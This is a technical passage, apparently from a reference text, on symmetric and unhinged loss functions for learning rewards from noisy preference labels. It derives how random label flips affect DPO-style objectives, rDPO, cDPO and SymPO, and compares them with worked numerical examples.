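ℓ(z) = min(1, max(0, (1 − z)/2)).

The ramp loss is 1 for margins below −1, falls with a constant slope of −½ between −1 and 1, and is 0 for larger margins. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry use a version twice as high, with K = 2, and add a steepness parameter to both the ramp and sigmoid losses. They also show that the probit loss, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution, is symmetric.

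The table gives the gradient weights, calculated for this reference.

| Reward margin z | −4 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.235 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Ramp loss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both symmetric losses are bounded between 0 and 1. They are also redescending, meaning the gradient weight falls to zero as the model's prediction contradicts the label more strongly. The sigmoid weight is the logistic weight multiplied by σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This factor hardly changes the weight of likely labels but nearly removes that of very unlikely ones. The ramp loss gives a pair zero weight once its margin is above 1 or below −1.

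The sigmoid loss is also a familiar loss under another name. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, studied the mean absolute error, which adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. For a preference pair, let p = σ(z) be the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label. The opposite label then has probability 1 − p, and the error is

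|1 − p| + |0 − (1 − p)| = 2(1 − p) = 2σ(−z),

which is twice the sigmoid loss. So the choice between the logistic and sigmoid losses is a choice between −log p and 1 − p. The second has a simple interpretation. If a judge picked winners at random using the model's probabilities, 1 − p would be the chance of disagreeing with the recorded label.

### What flips do to any loss

We can also see how random flips affect losses that aren't symmetric. Any loss is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

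e(z) = (ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z))/2 and o(z) = (ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z))/2.

Reversing a label leaves e(z) unchanged and changes the sign of o(z), so only the odd part depends on which response the annotator preferred. With flip rate ε, the expected loss for a pair is

e(z) + (1 − ε)o(z) − εo(z) = e(z) + (1 − 2ε)o(z).

Random flips shrink the odd part of the loss and leave the even part unchanged. In a symmetric loss the even part is the constant K/2, so shrinking the odd part doesn't change which model is best. In other losses, the even part gains weight relative to the odd part.

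The split itself comes from earlier work, although we made the calculation about flips for this reference. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, applied it to many common losses. For the logistic loss, the odd part is −z/2, and the even part is

e(z) = log(2 cosh(z/2)),

where cosh(t) = (exp(t) + exp(−t))/2. The even part is lowest at a margin of zero and rises equally on both sides. It therefore acts as regularization, a penalty that discourages large margins whichever response won. Dividing the expected loss by 1 − 2ε leaves the label term at −z/2 and multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − 2ε). With 20% flips, the penalty becomes 1.67 times as strong. That is enough to stop the margin at the balance point of 1.39, whereas without flips the margin keeps growing.

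If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the labels affect the logistic loss only through the average feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. Patrini and colleagues prove this for every loss whose odd part is linear. In expectation, random flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ε and don't change its direction. The wrong ranking on Long and Servedio's four pairs therefore comes from the stronger penalty on large margins, which falls mostly on the clear-cut pair.

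A loss doesn't have to be symmetric to tolerate random flips. The squared loss used by IPO is (z − 1)² = (z² + 1) − 2z, so flipping labels with probability ε moves its best margin for a single pair from 1 to 1 − 2ε. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) proved that if a linear classifier minimizes this loss, flips multiply all its weights by 1 − 2ε, so every score shrinks by the same factor and no prediction changes. They suspected that the same is true of other classifiers. By our calculation, it holds for any family of rewards in which multiplying a reward by a positive constant gives another member of the family.

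Van Rooyen and colleagues show that symmetry is necessary for a stronger kind of robustness, in which flips never change which of two models has the lower expected loss, even for models that assign scores at random. The squared loss is not robust in this sense because flips can change the order of two models that are both far from the best one.

Another approach is to correct the loss for the flips. Natarajan and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2013:

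((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z))/(1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the original loss on correct labels. It is e(z) + o(z)/(1 − 2ε), where dividing the odd part by 1 − 2ε cancels the shrinkage caused by the flips. Correcting the logistic loss this way requires an estimate of ε. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so a developer can leave it out.

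In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) extend the split to any number of classes. They subtract from each loss its average over all possible labels and prove that the remainder is the loss's only symmetric part, up to constants. For the logistic loss, the remainder is −z/2, which is the unhinged loss up to scale and an additive constant.

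### From classification to preference data

Research on symmetric losses began with the 0-1 loss, which satisfies the condition with K = 1 except when the two scores are tied. Manwani and Sastry showed that flipping labels at random with probability ε turns an error rate R into ε + (1 − 2ε)R, and noted that the 0-1 loss was already known to tolerate such flips. They also gave an example in which the logistic loss fails. Points at 5 and 10 on a line belong to one class, a point at 11 belongs to the other, and the classifier can only move a threshold. With correct labels, the logistic loss puts the threshold at 10.51, which classifies all three points correctly. When each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, the threshold moves to 9.86, which misclassifies the point at 10.

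The point at 5 causes most of this shift because it is so far from the threshold that its flipped labels outweigh its correct ones. By our calculation, the sigmoid loss puts the threshold at 10.53 with or without flips.

Manwani and Sastry also compared the losses on a standard dataset of iris flowers, using linear classifiers. Because the 0-1 loss has no useful slope, they minimized it with a search method that doesn't use gradients. At a 20% flip rate, accuracy on the correct labels was 97.1% with the 0-1 loss, compared with 97.5% without flips. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.7%.

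The 0-1 loss is too hard to minimize for large models, so researchers looked for smoother losses with the same property. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry identified the symmetry condition behind the earlier proof and showed that the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses satisfy it. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit the condition to Manwani and Sastry, whose earlier theorem covers only the 0-1 loss. Ghosh and colleagues also noted that a symmetric loss must be bounded if it is never negative, as they assumed. In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues dropped this assumption so they could use the unhinged loss, a straight line with no lower limit.

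Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry extended the theory to more than two classes in 2017 and tested the mean absolute error on neural networks. Of their six datasets, the closest to preference data is a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, because it has two classes. The accuracies below were measured on unflipped test labels and averaged over six runs.

| Flip rate in training | 0% | 15% | 30% |
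|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (cross-entropy) | 88.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.1% | 85.0% | 73.5% |

The mean absolute error did much better at both noise levels, but it still dropped almost 15 points with 30% flips, whereas the theorem for unlimited data predicts no drop.

In preference learning, Liang and colleagues added a sigmoid term to the DPO loss in 2024 as part of ROPO. Nishimori and colleagues then proposed Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) in 2025, which replaces the logistic loss entirely. With y₁ labelled better than y₂, it minimizes the average of

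ℓ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))),

where ℓ is any symmetric loss. The margin is the same as in DPO, so switching from one method to the other takes only a small change to the code. Nishimori and colleagues extend the proof to some asymmetric noise and argue that a reward with the right order is enough to improve a language model. A journal version followed: Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

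In SymPO, β also sets how steep the loss is as a function of the log-ratios. The ramp loss stops training on a pair at a margin of 1, which for β = 0.1 corresponds to the 22,000-fold change in the probability ratio mentioned earlier. The code printed in the 2025 paper leaves out a factor of ½ in the ramp formula. The loss is still symmetric without it, but training on a pair stops at a change of e⁵, or about 150-fold.

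### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the same flip rate for every pair. If the rate depends on the pair, the factor 1 − 2ε can no longer come outside the average, because each pair has its own factor. A pair with 10% flips keeps 0.8 of its weight, and one with 40% flips keeps only 0.2. Each pair's loss still favors the correct preference on average, but the noisier pair counts a quarter as much. If no available model fits all the pairs well, these unequal weights can change which model is best.

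The same proof works when the correct labels are themselves uncertain because they come from a Bradley-Terry model. If random flips then reverse some of these labels, L is the average loss over the labels before the flips.

A second assumption is that the averages cover every possible pattern of flips, but a real dataset contains only one. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry say that their theorem concerns the true expected loss and is only a plausibility argument for finite data. For the 0-1 error, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry show that flips at rate ε can multiply the guaranteed limit on the extra error from finite data by 1/(1 − 2ε), or about 1.67 when 20% of labels are flipped. This guarantee applies when the family of models is limited enough for its predictions to generalize.

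Large networks can violate that condition by memorizing their labels. When each pair appears once, a network that fits every recorded label, including the flipped ones, can bring the average sigmoid loss arbitrarily close to zero, its lower bound. Fully minimizing the loss would therefore mean learning the errors, so any protection against memorization has to come from the course of training. At a margin of −4, a flipped pair's sigmoid weight is about 1/56 of its logistic weight, so training with the sigmoid loss changes that margin much more slowly.

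The proof also assumes that training finds the minimizer. As the single-pair calculation showed, the sigmoid loss may have no finite minimizer. Nishimori and colleagues therefore prove their ranking result for any sequence of rewards whose loss approaches the lowest possible value. Gradient descent may not produce such a sequence, because the sigmoid and ramp losses aren't convex and become flat at large negative margins. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry warn that the mean absolute error trains slowly because its gradient can quickly become very small.

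## What happens when the loss is a straight line?

Unlike the sigmoid and ramp losses, the unhinged loss is convex and never becomes flat:

ℓ(z) = 1 − z.

Van Rooyen and colleagues obtained the unhinged loss, 1 − z, by removing the floor at zero from the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). It is convex, like any straight line, and also symmetric, because the losses at z and −z sum to a constant: (1 − z) + (1 + z) = 2. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so every pair has a gradient weight of 1, regardless of how well the model's prediction matches the label.

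Long and Servedio's negative result doesn't apply to the unhinged loss, because it covers only convex losses that approach zero as the margin grows, and the unhinged loss keeps falling below zero. Suppose a pair has a lead of 100 and 20% of its labels are flipped. The logistic loss is almost 0 on correct copies and 100 on flipped ones, an average of 20. The unhinged loss is −99 on correct copies and 101 on flipped ones, an average of −59. The gain on the correct copies outweighs the penalty on the flipped ones, so lowering the model's confidence would increase the average unhinged loss.

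Lemire Paquin and colleagues contrast the unhinged loss with the sigmoid and ramp losses, which tolerate flipped labels by giving less weight to labels that contradict the model. The unhinged loss instead keeps full weight on labels the model already agrees with.

### The only convex symmetric loss

Only a straight-line loss is both convex and symmetric. If ℓ(z) is convex, so is its mirror image ℓ(−z). Symmetry makes ℓ(−z) equal to K − ℓ(z), so ℓ must also be concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this result for two classes, where the unhinged loss is unique up to scaling and added constants.

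For more than two classes, Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove the same for a loss equal to the average of all the scores minus the labelled class's score. Their theorem considers nontrivial losses that are convex and symmetric, never rise when the labelled class's score rises and the others stay fixed, and stay the same when the classes are renumbered. With two responses as the classes and their rewards as the scores, the formula gives −z/2.

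A symmetric loss that is convex and not constant therefore has no lower limit. If a response has probability P of being recorded as preferred and the model scores it m higher than the other response, the expected unhinged loss is 1 − (2P − 1)m. This keeps falling without limit as m grows, even when P is only 51%.

Some other limit has to stop the growth. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if every margin must lie between −B and B, the best classifier gives each example a margin of B in favor of the more probable label. The loss is therefore classification-calibrated, and the limit doesn't weaken its tolerance of flips. They also show that when B is at least 1, a classifier's extra errors, compared with the best possible classifier, are at most its extra unhinged loss on correct labels. This extra loss equals 1/(1 − 2ε) times the extra loss on the recorded labels.

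A reward model can't set each margin separately, so the rewards it learns depend on how they are limited. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often and each reward must lie between two fixed values. By our calculation, minimizing the unhinged loss then gives the upper value to every response that wins more than half of its comparisons and the lower value to every response that wins less than half, so the rewards no longer separate a good response from an excellent one. If the limit is instead on the overall length of the reward vector, each reward becomes proportional to the response's share of wins minus one half.

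### The average difference between preferred and rejected responses

The solution is simple when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w be the list of weights, and let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The margin is the dot product w · d, and the average loss over the dataset is

1 − w · d̄,

where d̄ is the average of d. If the length of w can't exceed B, the dot product is largest when w points in the same direction as d̄:

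w = B d̄/|d̄|.

Van Rooyen and colleagues use a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² instead of a fixed limit, which gives w = d̄/λ. Changing λ rescales all the rewards but doesn't change their order, so a developer who needs only the order doesn't have to tune λ.

Flipping a label changes d to −d, so random flips multiply d̄ by 1 − 2ε. This shortens w without changing its direction. The table gives the unhinged solution for Long and Servedio's four pairs with λ = 1 (calculated for this reference).

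| Pair | Accuracy difference | Politeness difference | Margin, correct labels | Margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear-cut pair | 1 | 0 | 0.2875 | 0.1725 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0125 each | 0.0075 each |
| One polite pair | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0238 | 0.0143 |
| Average difference | 0.2875 | 0.0375 | | |

The weights are 0.2875 for accuracy and 0.0375 for politeness, and flips multiply both by 0.6. All four pairs stay in the right order. When van Rooyen and colleagues trained on 800 examples from a similar dataset, the unhinged classifier made no errors with 40% of labels flipped, while the hinge-loss classifier averaged 42% error.

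The unhinged loss can also fail when every label is correct. In an example made for this reference, the better response leads by 1 in accuracy in all three pairs. It leads by 8 in politeness in the first pair and trails by 1 in the other two. A reward based only on accuracy would rank every pair correctly. But the average difference is 1 for accuracy and 2 for politeness, so the last two pairs get negative margins. The first pair dominates because the loss keeps falling as its margin grows, even after the model ranks it correctly.

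The squared loss solves this example exactly, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. It also tolerates random flips with linear models. But on Long and Servedio's four pairs, it gives weights of 1.13 and 2.10 and misranks the two identical pairs, even with correct labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues say that neither loss is better in general when the family of models is limited. Flips do no extra harm in either example, but tolerating them helps little if the loss already picks a bad reward from correct labels.

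### Strong regularization has a similar effect

Other convex losses behave like the unhinged loss when a penalty keeps the margins small. A support vector machine (SVM) minimizes the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)|w|². Let R be the length of the longest feature vector, or in our setting the longest difference d. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if λ is at least R², no margin at the solution exceeds 1. The hinge loss equals 1 − z at such margins, so the SVM and the unhinged loss have the same solution. An SVM with a penalty this strong therefore tolerates random flips.

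They prove a limiting version for every twice-differentiable loss that Long and Servedio's theorem covers, including the logistic loss. As λ grows, the margins shrink towards zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, and the weights turn towards d̄. A small penalty is sometimes enough. For the logistic loss on the four pairs with 20% flips, we calculate that any λ above about 0.0027 puts all four in the right order.

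Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend the idea to simple neural networks. They bound how much worse a network can do on the unhinged loss when it is trained with another suitable loss. The bound shrinks as the layers' weights get smaller, so weight decay, which penalizes large weights, may give some protection against flipped labels with any of these losses. The bound doesn't show how much protection a large language model would get.

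### The straight line in DPO

With y₁ labelled better than y₂, putting the implicit reward into the unhinged loss gives

1 − β log π(y₁) + β log π(y₂) + β log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)).

The last term doesn't contain the trained model, so the reference model doesn't affect the gradient and matters only as the starting point. The coefficient β, which normally controls how far the model can drift from the reference, now only scales the gradient.

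Of the other two terms, log π(y₁) can't rise above zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, but log π(y₂) can fall without limit. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Making the preferred response certain would lower the loss by 46β. Reducing the rejected response's probability to 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower it by the same amount, and reducing it further to 10⁻⁶⁰ would lower it by another 46β. Nothing in the loss stops the rejected response's probability from going to zero, or requires the preferred response to become more likely.

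The logistic loss also falls as the margin widens, but its gradient shrinks. If a pair's margin grows at a rate equal to its gradient weight, the margin takes 10 units of time to go from 0 to 10 under the unhinged loss and about 22,000 under the logistic loss (calculated for this reference). Under the unhinged loss, a flipped pair that the model can fit separately also gets the full gradient, so one wrong label can make a good response's probability collapse.

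Even though its push fades, DPO has a problem that *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls likelihood underdetermination. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount. Researchers have often observed both falling during DPO training, which leaves more probability for responses that nobody labelled. The unhinged loss depends on the same difference, so it has the same problem.

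### Curvature holds the model near the reference

Tang and colleagues explain what the straight line lacks. Near the start of training, when margins are small, any smooth loss is approximately

ℓ(z) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)z + ½ℓ″(0)z².

The first-order term pushes the margin up in favor of the preferred response. The second-order term is smallest at a margin of zero, where the trained model agrees with the reference on the pair, so it pulls the model back toward the reference. Tang and colleagues measure the strength of this pull relative to the push as |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|. We calculated the values below.

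| Loss | Slope at zero | Curvature at zero | Relative regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared loss used by IPO equals 2(1 − z) + z² − 1, which is twice the unhinged loss plus a penalty on large margins. Like the unhinged loss, the sigmoid loss has no curvature at zero. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that this holds for every smooth symmetric loss, because symmetry makes all the even derivatives vanish there. But the sigmoid loss flattens at large margins, so its gradient shrinks as the logistic loss's does.

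A loss's behavior at large margins also matters in practice. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses and many values of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The best results were similar for all six losses. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best with β around 1, and the other four mostly did best with β around 10. Curvature at zero can't fully explain this difference, because the exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss. But the squared loss pushes a margin back down once it exceeds 1, while the exponential loss keeps pushing it up. A developer could compensate for these differences by choosing another β, but not with the unhinged loss, because β only scales the whole loss.

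Curvature is also an imperfect substitute for the drift penalty in RLHF, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence matches that of a squared penalty on the log-ratios of responses drawn from the current model. The curvature term penalizes only responses in the dataset, so the two penalties can differ as the trained model moves away from the reference.

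Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss exactly, for margins of any size. Let s(y) be the probability that response y beats another randomly drawn response, minus one half. Averaged over all pairs, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first, the unhinged part, is −β times the average of s(y) log π(y). Minimizing it raises the log-probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second is the even part of the logistic loss, minus a constant, which penalizes large margins whichever response won.

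Because this penalty needs no labels, a developer can apply it to responses outside the dataset. Guo and colleagues prove that applying it to every possible response removes the underdetermination if an optimum exists. To make this computationally feasible, they treat all unlabelled responses as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

The penalty also has to be strong enough. Guo and colleagues' condition for an optimum requires each response's score in the data, suitably weighted, to be smaller than α/2 in absolute value, where α is the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, only the unhinged part remains, and no optimum exists unless every response has a score of zero.

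### Two DPO losses that add a straight line

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply Natarajan and colleagues' noise correction to DPO's logistic loss ℓ and call the result rDPO. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε:

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

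Since log(1 + exp(z)) = z + log(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this into the correction formula and into the cDPO loss gives two identities, calculated for this reference:

rDPO loss = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO loss = ℓ(z) + εz.

rDPO adds a multiple of the unhinged loss, apart from a constant, and cDPO subtracts one. Chowdhury and colleagues state the equivalent result for gradient weights: rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair, and cDPO subtracts ε. With ε = 0.2, the weights are as follows (our calculation).

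| Reward margin z | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

rDPO pushes harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It works on average because the extra push favors the correct response more often than the wrong one. With ε = 0.4, the weights lie between 2 and 3, so the loss is already close to a straight line.

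rDPO also inherits the unhinged loss's lack of a lower limit, so a pair that appears once in the data never stops pushing its margin up. Chowdhury and colleagues exclude unlimited growth in their proofs by assuming bounded parameters. Individual labels become unreliable as well. For a pair with a lead of 4 and 40% flips, the rDPO loss averages 0.018, the same as the logistic loss on the correct label, but its standard deviation over the flips is 9.8 (calculated for this reference). Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, and say they tune it by cross-validation in practice.

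Label smoothing does the opposite of correcting for flips. The cDPO loss on a correct label equals the expected logistic loss after flips at rate ε, so smoothing clean data has the same average effect as adding noise to it. If 20% of the labels are already flipped, smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers the balance point from 1.39 to 0.75 by our calculation. But at the same ε, cDPO gives even a pair with a single label a finite target margin of 1.39, which limits how far the model can memorize a wrong label.

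In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained without flips also averaged 0.99. This is the order the identities suggest. But with 16 pairs per step, the run covered the data only 1.6 times, so it hardly tests how the lack of a lower limit affects longer training.

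## Is getting the order right enough to train a policy?

When labels flip at random, the sigmoid and ramp losses still favor rewards that score the better response higher, but the size of the gap no longer reflects how strongly people prefer it. The order is enough for picking the best of several responses, because every reward that orders them correctly picks the same one. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. It tunes a policy, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible responses. With a KL penalty of strength β, a gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(Δ/β).

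### Counting misordered pairs

The most direct way to learn an order is to count the pairs that the model ranks wrongly and make that count as small as possible. Divided by the number of pairs, the count is the average 0-1 loss, for which gradient-based training needs a smooth stand-in, such as a sigmoid loss with adjustable steepness k:

1/(1 + exp(kz)).

By our calculation, a pair with a margin of −0.5 counts as 0.62 of an error when k = 1 and 0.993 when k = 10. As the stand-in gets closer to a true count, it leaves less to learn from. At k = 20, the slope at that margin is 0.0009, compared with 0.235 at k = 1. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a straight slope, which a developer can steepen in the same way.

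Economists studied this objective long before language models. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, traces it to Manski's maximum score estimator of 1975, which looks for the weighted sum of features that predicts the most choices correctly. In 1992, Horowitz replaced the jump in the objective with a smooth curve that becomes steeper as the data grow. The error of Manski's estimator shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times the data. If the noise varies smoothly enough, the error of Horowitz's version shrinks at close to the usual rate of n^(−1/2), at which halving it takes four times the data.

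### Wrong labels on single items

Classification has a closely related objective, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Maximizing the AUC therefore means minimizing the 0-1 loss over all pairs of a good and a bad item, with the same margin r(a) − r(b) as in preference learning. However, the labels apply to individual items rather than to pairs, and some items are wrongly labeled good or bad.

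Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) worked out how sorting errors change the loss in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. Suppose 80% of the items in the good pile and 30% of those in the bad pile are really good. Pair a random item from the good pile with one from the bad pile, and let R be the model's sigmoid loss if the piles were sorted correctly. The following breakdown was calculated for this reference.

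| Item from the good pile, item from the bad pile | Share of pairs | Average sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 56% | R |
| Bad, good | 6% | 1 − R |
| Both good or both bad | 38% | 0.5 |

Pairs of equal quality average 0.5 because each is as likely to occur in one order as in the other, and the losses for the two orders add up to 1. The total is 0.5R + 0.25, so the model with the lowest R also has the lowest loss on the badly sorted piles. In general, if the shares of good items in the two piles are p and q, with p > q, a symmetric loss becomes

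(p − q)R + K(1 − p + q)/2.

If the loss isn't symmetric, the 44% of pairs in the last two rows add terms that depend on the model and can change which model is best. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found in experiments that symmetric losses did significantly better than many common alternatives when labels were corrupted. With a symmetric loss, the developer also doesn't need to know p or q. This is useful because nobody can estimate them from the corrupted piles alone without restrictive assumptions, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*.

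On average, the sorting errors in the example have the same effect as flipping 25% of pairwise labels at random, but with finite data they do more damage. If each pile holds 100 items, there are 10,000 pairs but only 200 labels. A bad answer in the good pile appears in 100 pairs, all of them either reversed or uninformative, whereas a mistake in a direct comparison of two responses spoils only that pair. Preference pairs built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have item noise, so they are not independent evidence.

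The 2019 paper also proposes the barrier hinge loss. Since the only convex symmetric loss is a straight line with no lower limit, Charoenphakdee and colleagues kept convexity and required symmetry only over part of the range of margins. Giving up symmetry outside that part keeps the loss from falling below zero. The ordinary hinge loss is also symmetric for margins from −1 to 1. With either loss, the protection against flipped labels lasts only while the margins stay inside the symmetric range.

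### From the right order to a better policy

Nishimori and colleagues argue that the right order is enough to improve a language model. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if, for any two responses, it is higher for the one with the higher true reward. They state in Theorem 2 that minimizing any classification-calibrated loss gives such a reward. Calibration makes the learned reward higher for the response that wins more than half of the comparisons between the two, and they assume that this is the response with the higher true reward.

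Theorem 1 then moves from the reward to the policy. As in the derivation of DPO, tuning with a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by

w(a) = exp(r(a)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A higher reward means a larger multiplier, so if r is rank-preserving, responses with higher true rewards get larger multipliers. The average of w under the reference model is 1. The change in expected true reward is therefore

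E[r_true · w] − E[r_true] · E[w],

with all averages taken under the reference model. This is the covariance of r_true and w, and it is positive because the two rise together. The same argument works for SymPO, where the implicit reward already is β times the logarithm of the multiplier.

Combining the theorems with the symmetry proof, they conclude that training with a symmetric loss on flipped labels gives a policy better than the reference. This conclusion requires several assumptions:

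- The response with the higher true reward wins more than half of the comparisons, before any flips.
- Every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.
- The reference model gives every response a positive probability, and at least two responses differ in true reward.
- Labels flip at a rate below one half that doesn't depend on the responses.
- Training reaches the lowest possible expected loss, and tuning finds the exact optimum among all policies.

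Language datasets are far from meeting the coverage assumption. A typical one has two responses per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. The model has to infer the order of all the others by generalizing, which the theorem does not cover. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. For the sigmoid and ramp losses, a bound by Charoenphakdee and colleagues also applies when training is imperfect. The share of wrongly ranked pairs exceeds the lowest achievable share by at most twice the amount by which the loss exceeds its own minimum.

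Theorem 2 also covers fewer losses than its wording suggests. Calibration describes the case where training can choose each pair's margin freely, but when the margins come from a single reward, the margin of a over c must equal that of a over b plus that of b over c. In their 2021 overview, Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the hinge loss is classification-calibrated but isn't guaranteed to maximize the AUC. A similar failure occurs with preferences. In an example calculated for this reference, three responses have true rewards of 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and annotators who follow Bradley-Terry compare all pairs equally often. The hinge loss is lowest for rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so the second and third responses tie.

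The unhinged loss, which Nishimori and colleagues also list, fails in another way. On the same three responses, the rewards 1, 0 and 0.1 put the last two in the wrong order but still have a positive average margin, so multiplying them by a large enough number makes the loss arbitrarily low. The theorem does hold for the sigmoid and ramp losses, because spreading the rewards far apart in the right order minimizes the loss on every pair at once.

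### How much better is "better"?

The table below, calculated for this report, uses three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Every learned reward in the table puts the responses in the right order.

| Reward used for tuning | Resulting probabilities | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.667 |
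| 0, 0.001, 0.002 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.670 |
| 0, 9.9, 10 | 0%, 47.5%, 52.5% | 5.725 |
| 0, 1, 10 (true reward) | 0%, 0.01%, 99.98% | 9.998 |

All three tuned policies improve on the reference, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but one gains 0.003 and another gains 6.3. The reward 0, 9.9, 10 does badly because it scores the middle response almost as high as the best one, so tuning gives them similar probabilities. Without more information about the gaps, the guaranteed gain can be arbitrarily small.

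The guarantee also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model picks uniformly among three responses whose true rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the learned rewards are 0, 100 and 200. The developer wants to maximize the expected true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, with β = 1. Tuning on the learned rewards produces a policy that almost always gives the best response, which raises the expected true reward from 0.1 to 0.2. But the policy's KL divergence is 1.10, so it scores −0.90 on the developer's objective, while the reference model scores 0.1.

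If the policy can't set every probability freely, even the improvement in true reward can disappear. Return to the true rewards 0, 1 and 10 and suppose that the model can learn only two new behaviors. It can play safe and always give the middle response, or gamble and give the best and the worst response half of the time each. Gambling earns an expected true reward of 5 and playing safe earns 1. With the learned reward 0, 9.9, 10, however, playing safe scores 8.80 after the KL penalty, the reference 6.63 and gambling 4.59. Tuning picks the safe policy, whose true reward of 1 is well below the reference's 3.67. Every pair of responses is in the right order, but an order of single responses doesn't determine the order of gambles between them. (Both examples were calculated for this reference.)

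### Recovering the gaps without a known link

What we can infer about the reward gaps from the labels depends on the link, the function that turns a gap into a probability of winning. Bradley-Terry fixes the link as σ. Kallus leaves it unknown and assumes only that the same increasing function applies to all pairs.

| Assumption about the labels | What unlimited data can determine |
|---|---|
| The link is known, as in Bradley-Terry | The gaps |
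| The same unknown link applies to every pair | The gaps, up to a common scale |
| The better response wins more than half the time | The order, and little more |

The last row is the setting of the maximum score estimator, which allows a different link for each pair. Two rewards that order every pair the same way then fit the data equally well, so magnitudes can be recovered only for very simple rewards, such as linear ones.

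For the middle row, one of Kallus's methods ranks comparisons against each other. Let s be the margin of a recorded comparison, positive when the model agrees with the label. The 0-1 loss depends only on whether s > 0 for each comparison. Kallus's ranking objective takes two comparisons at a time and depends on whether their margins add up to more than zero. Contradicting a label is therefore penalized more heavily when the model predicts a large gap than when it predicts a small one, because a large negative margin makes more of these sums negative.

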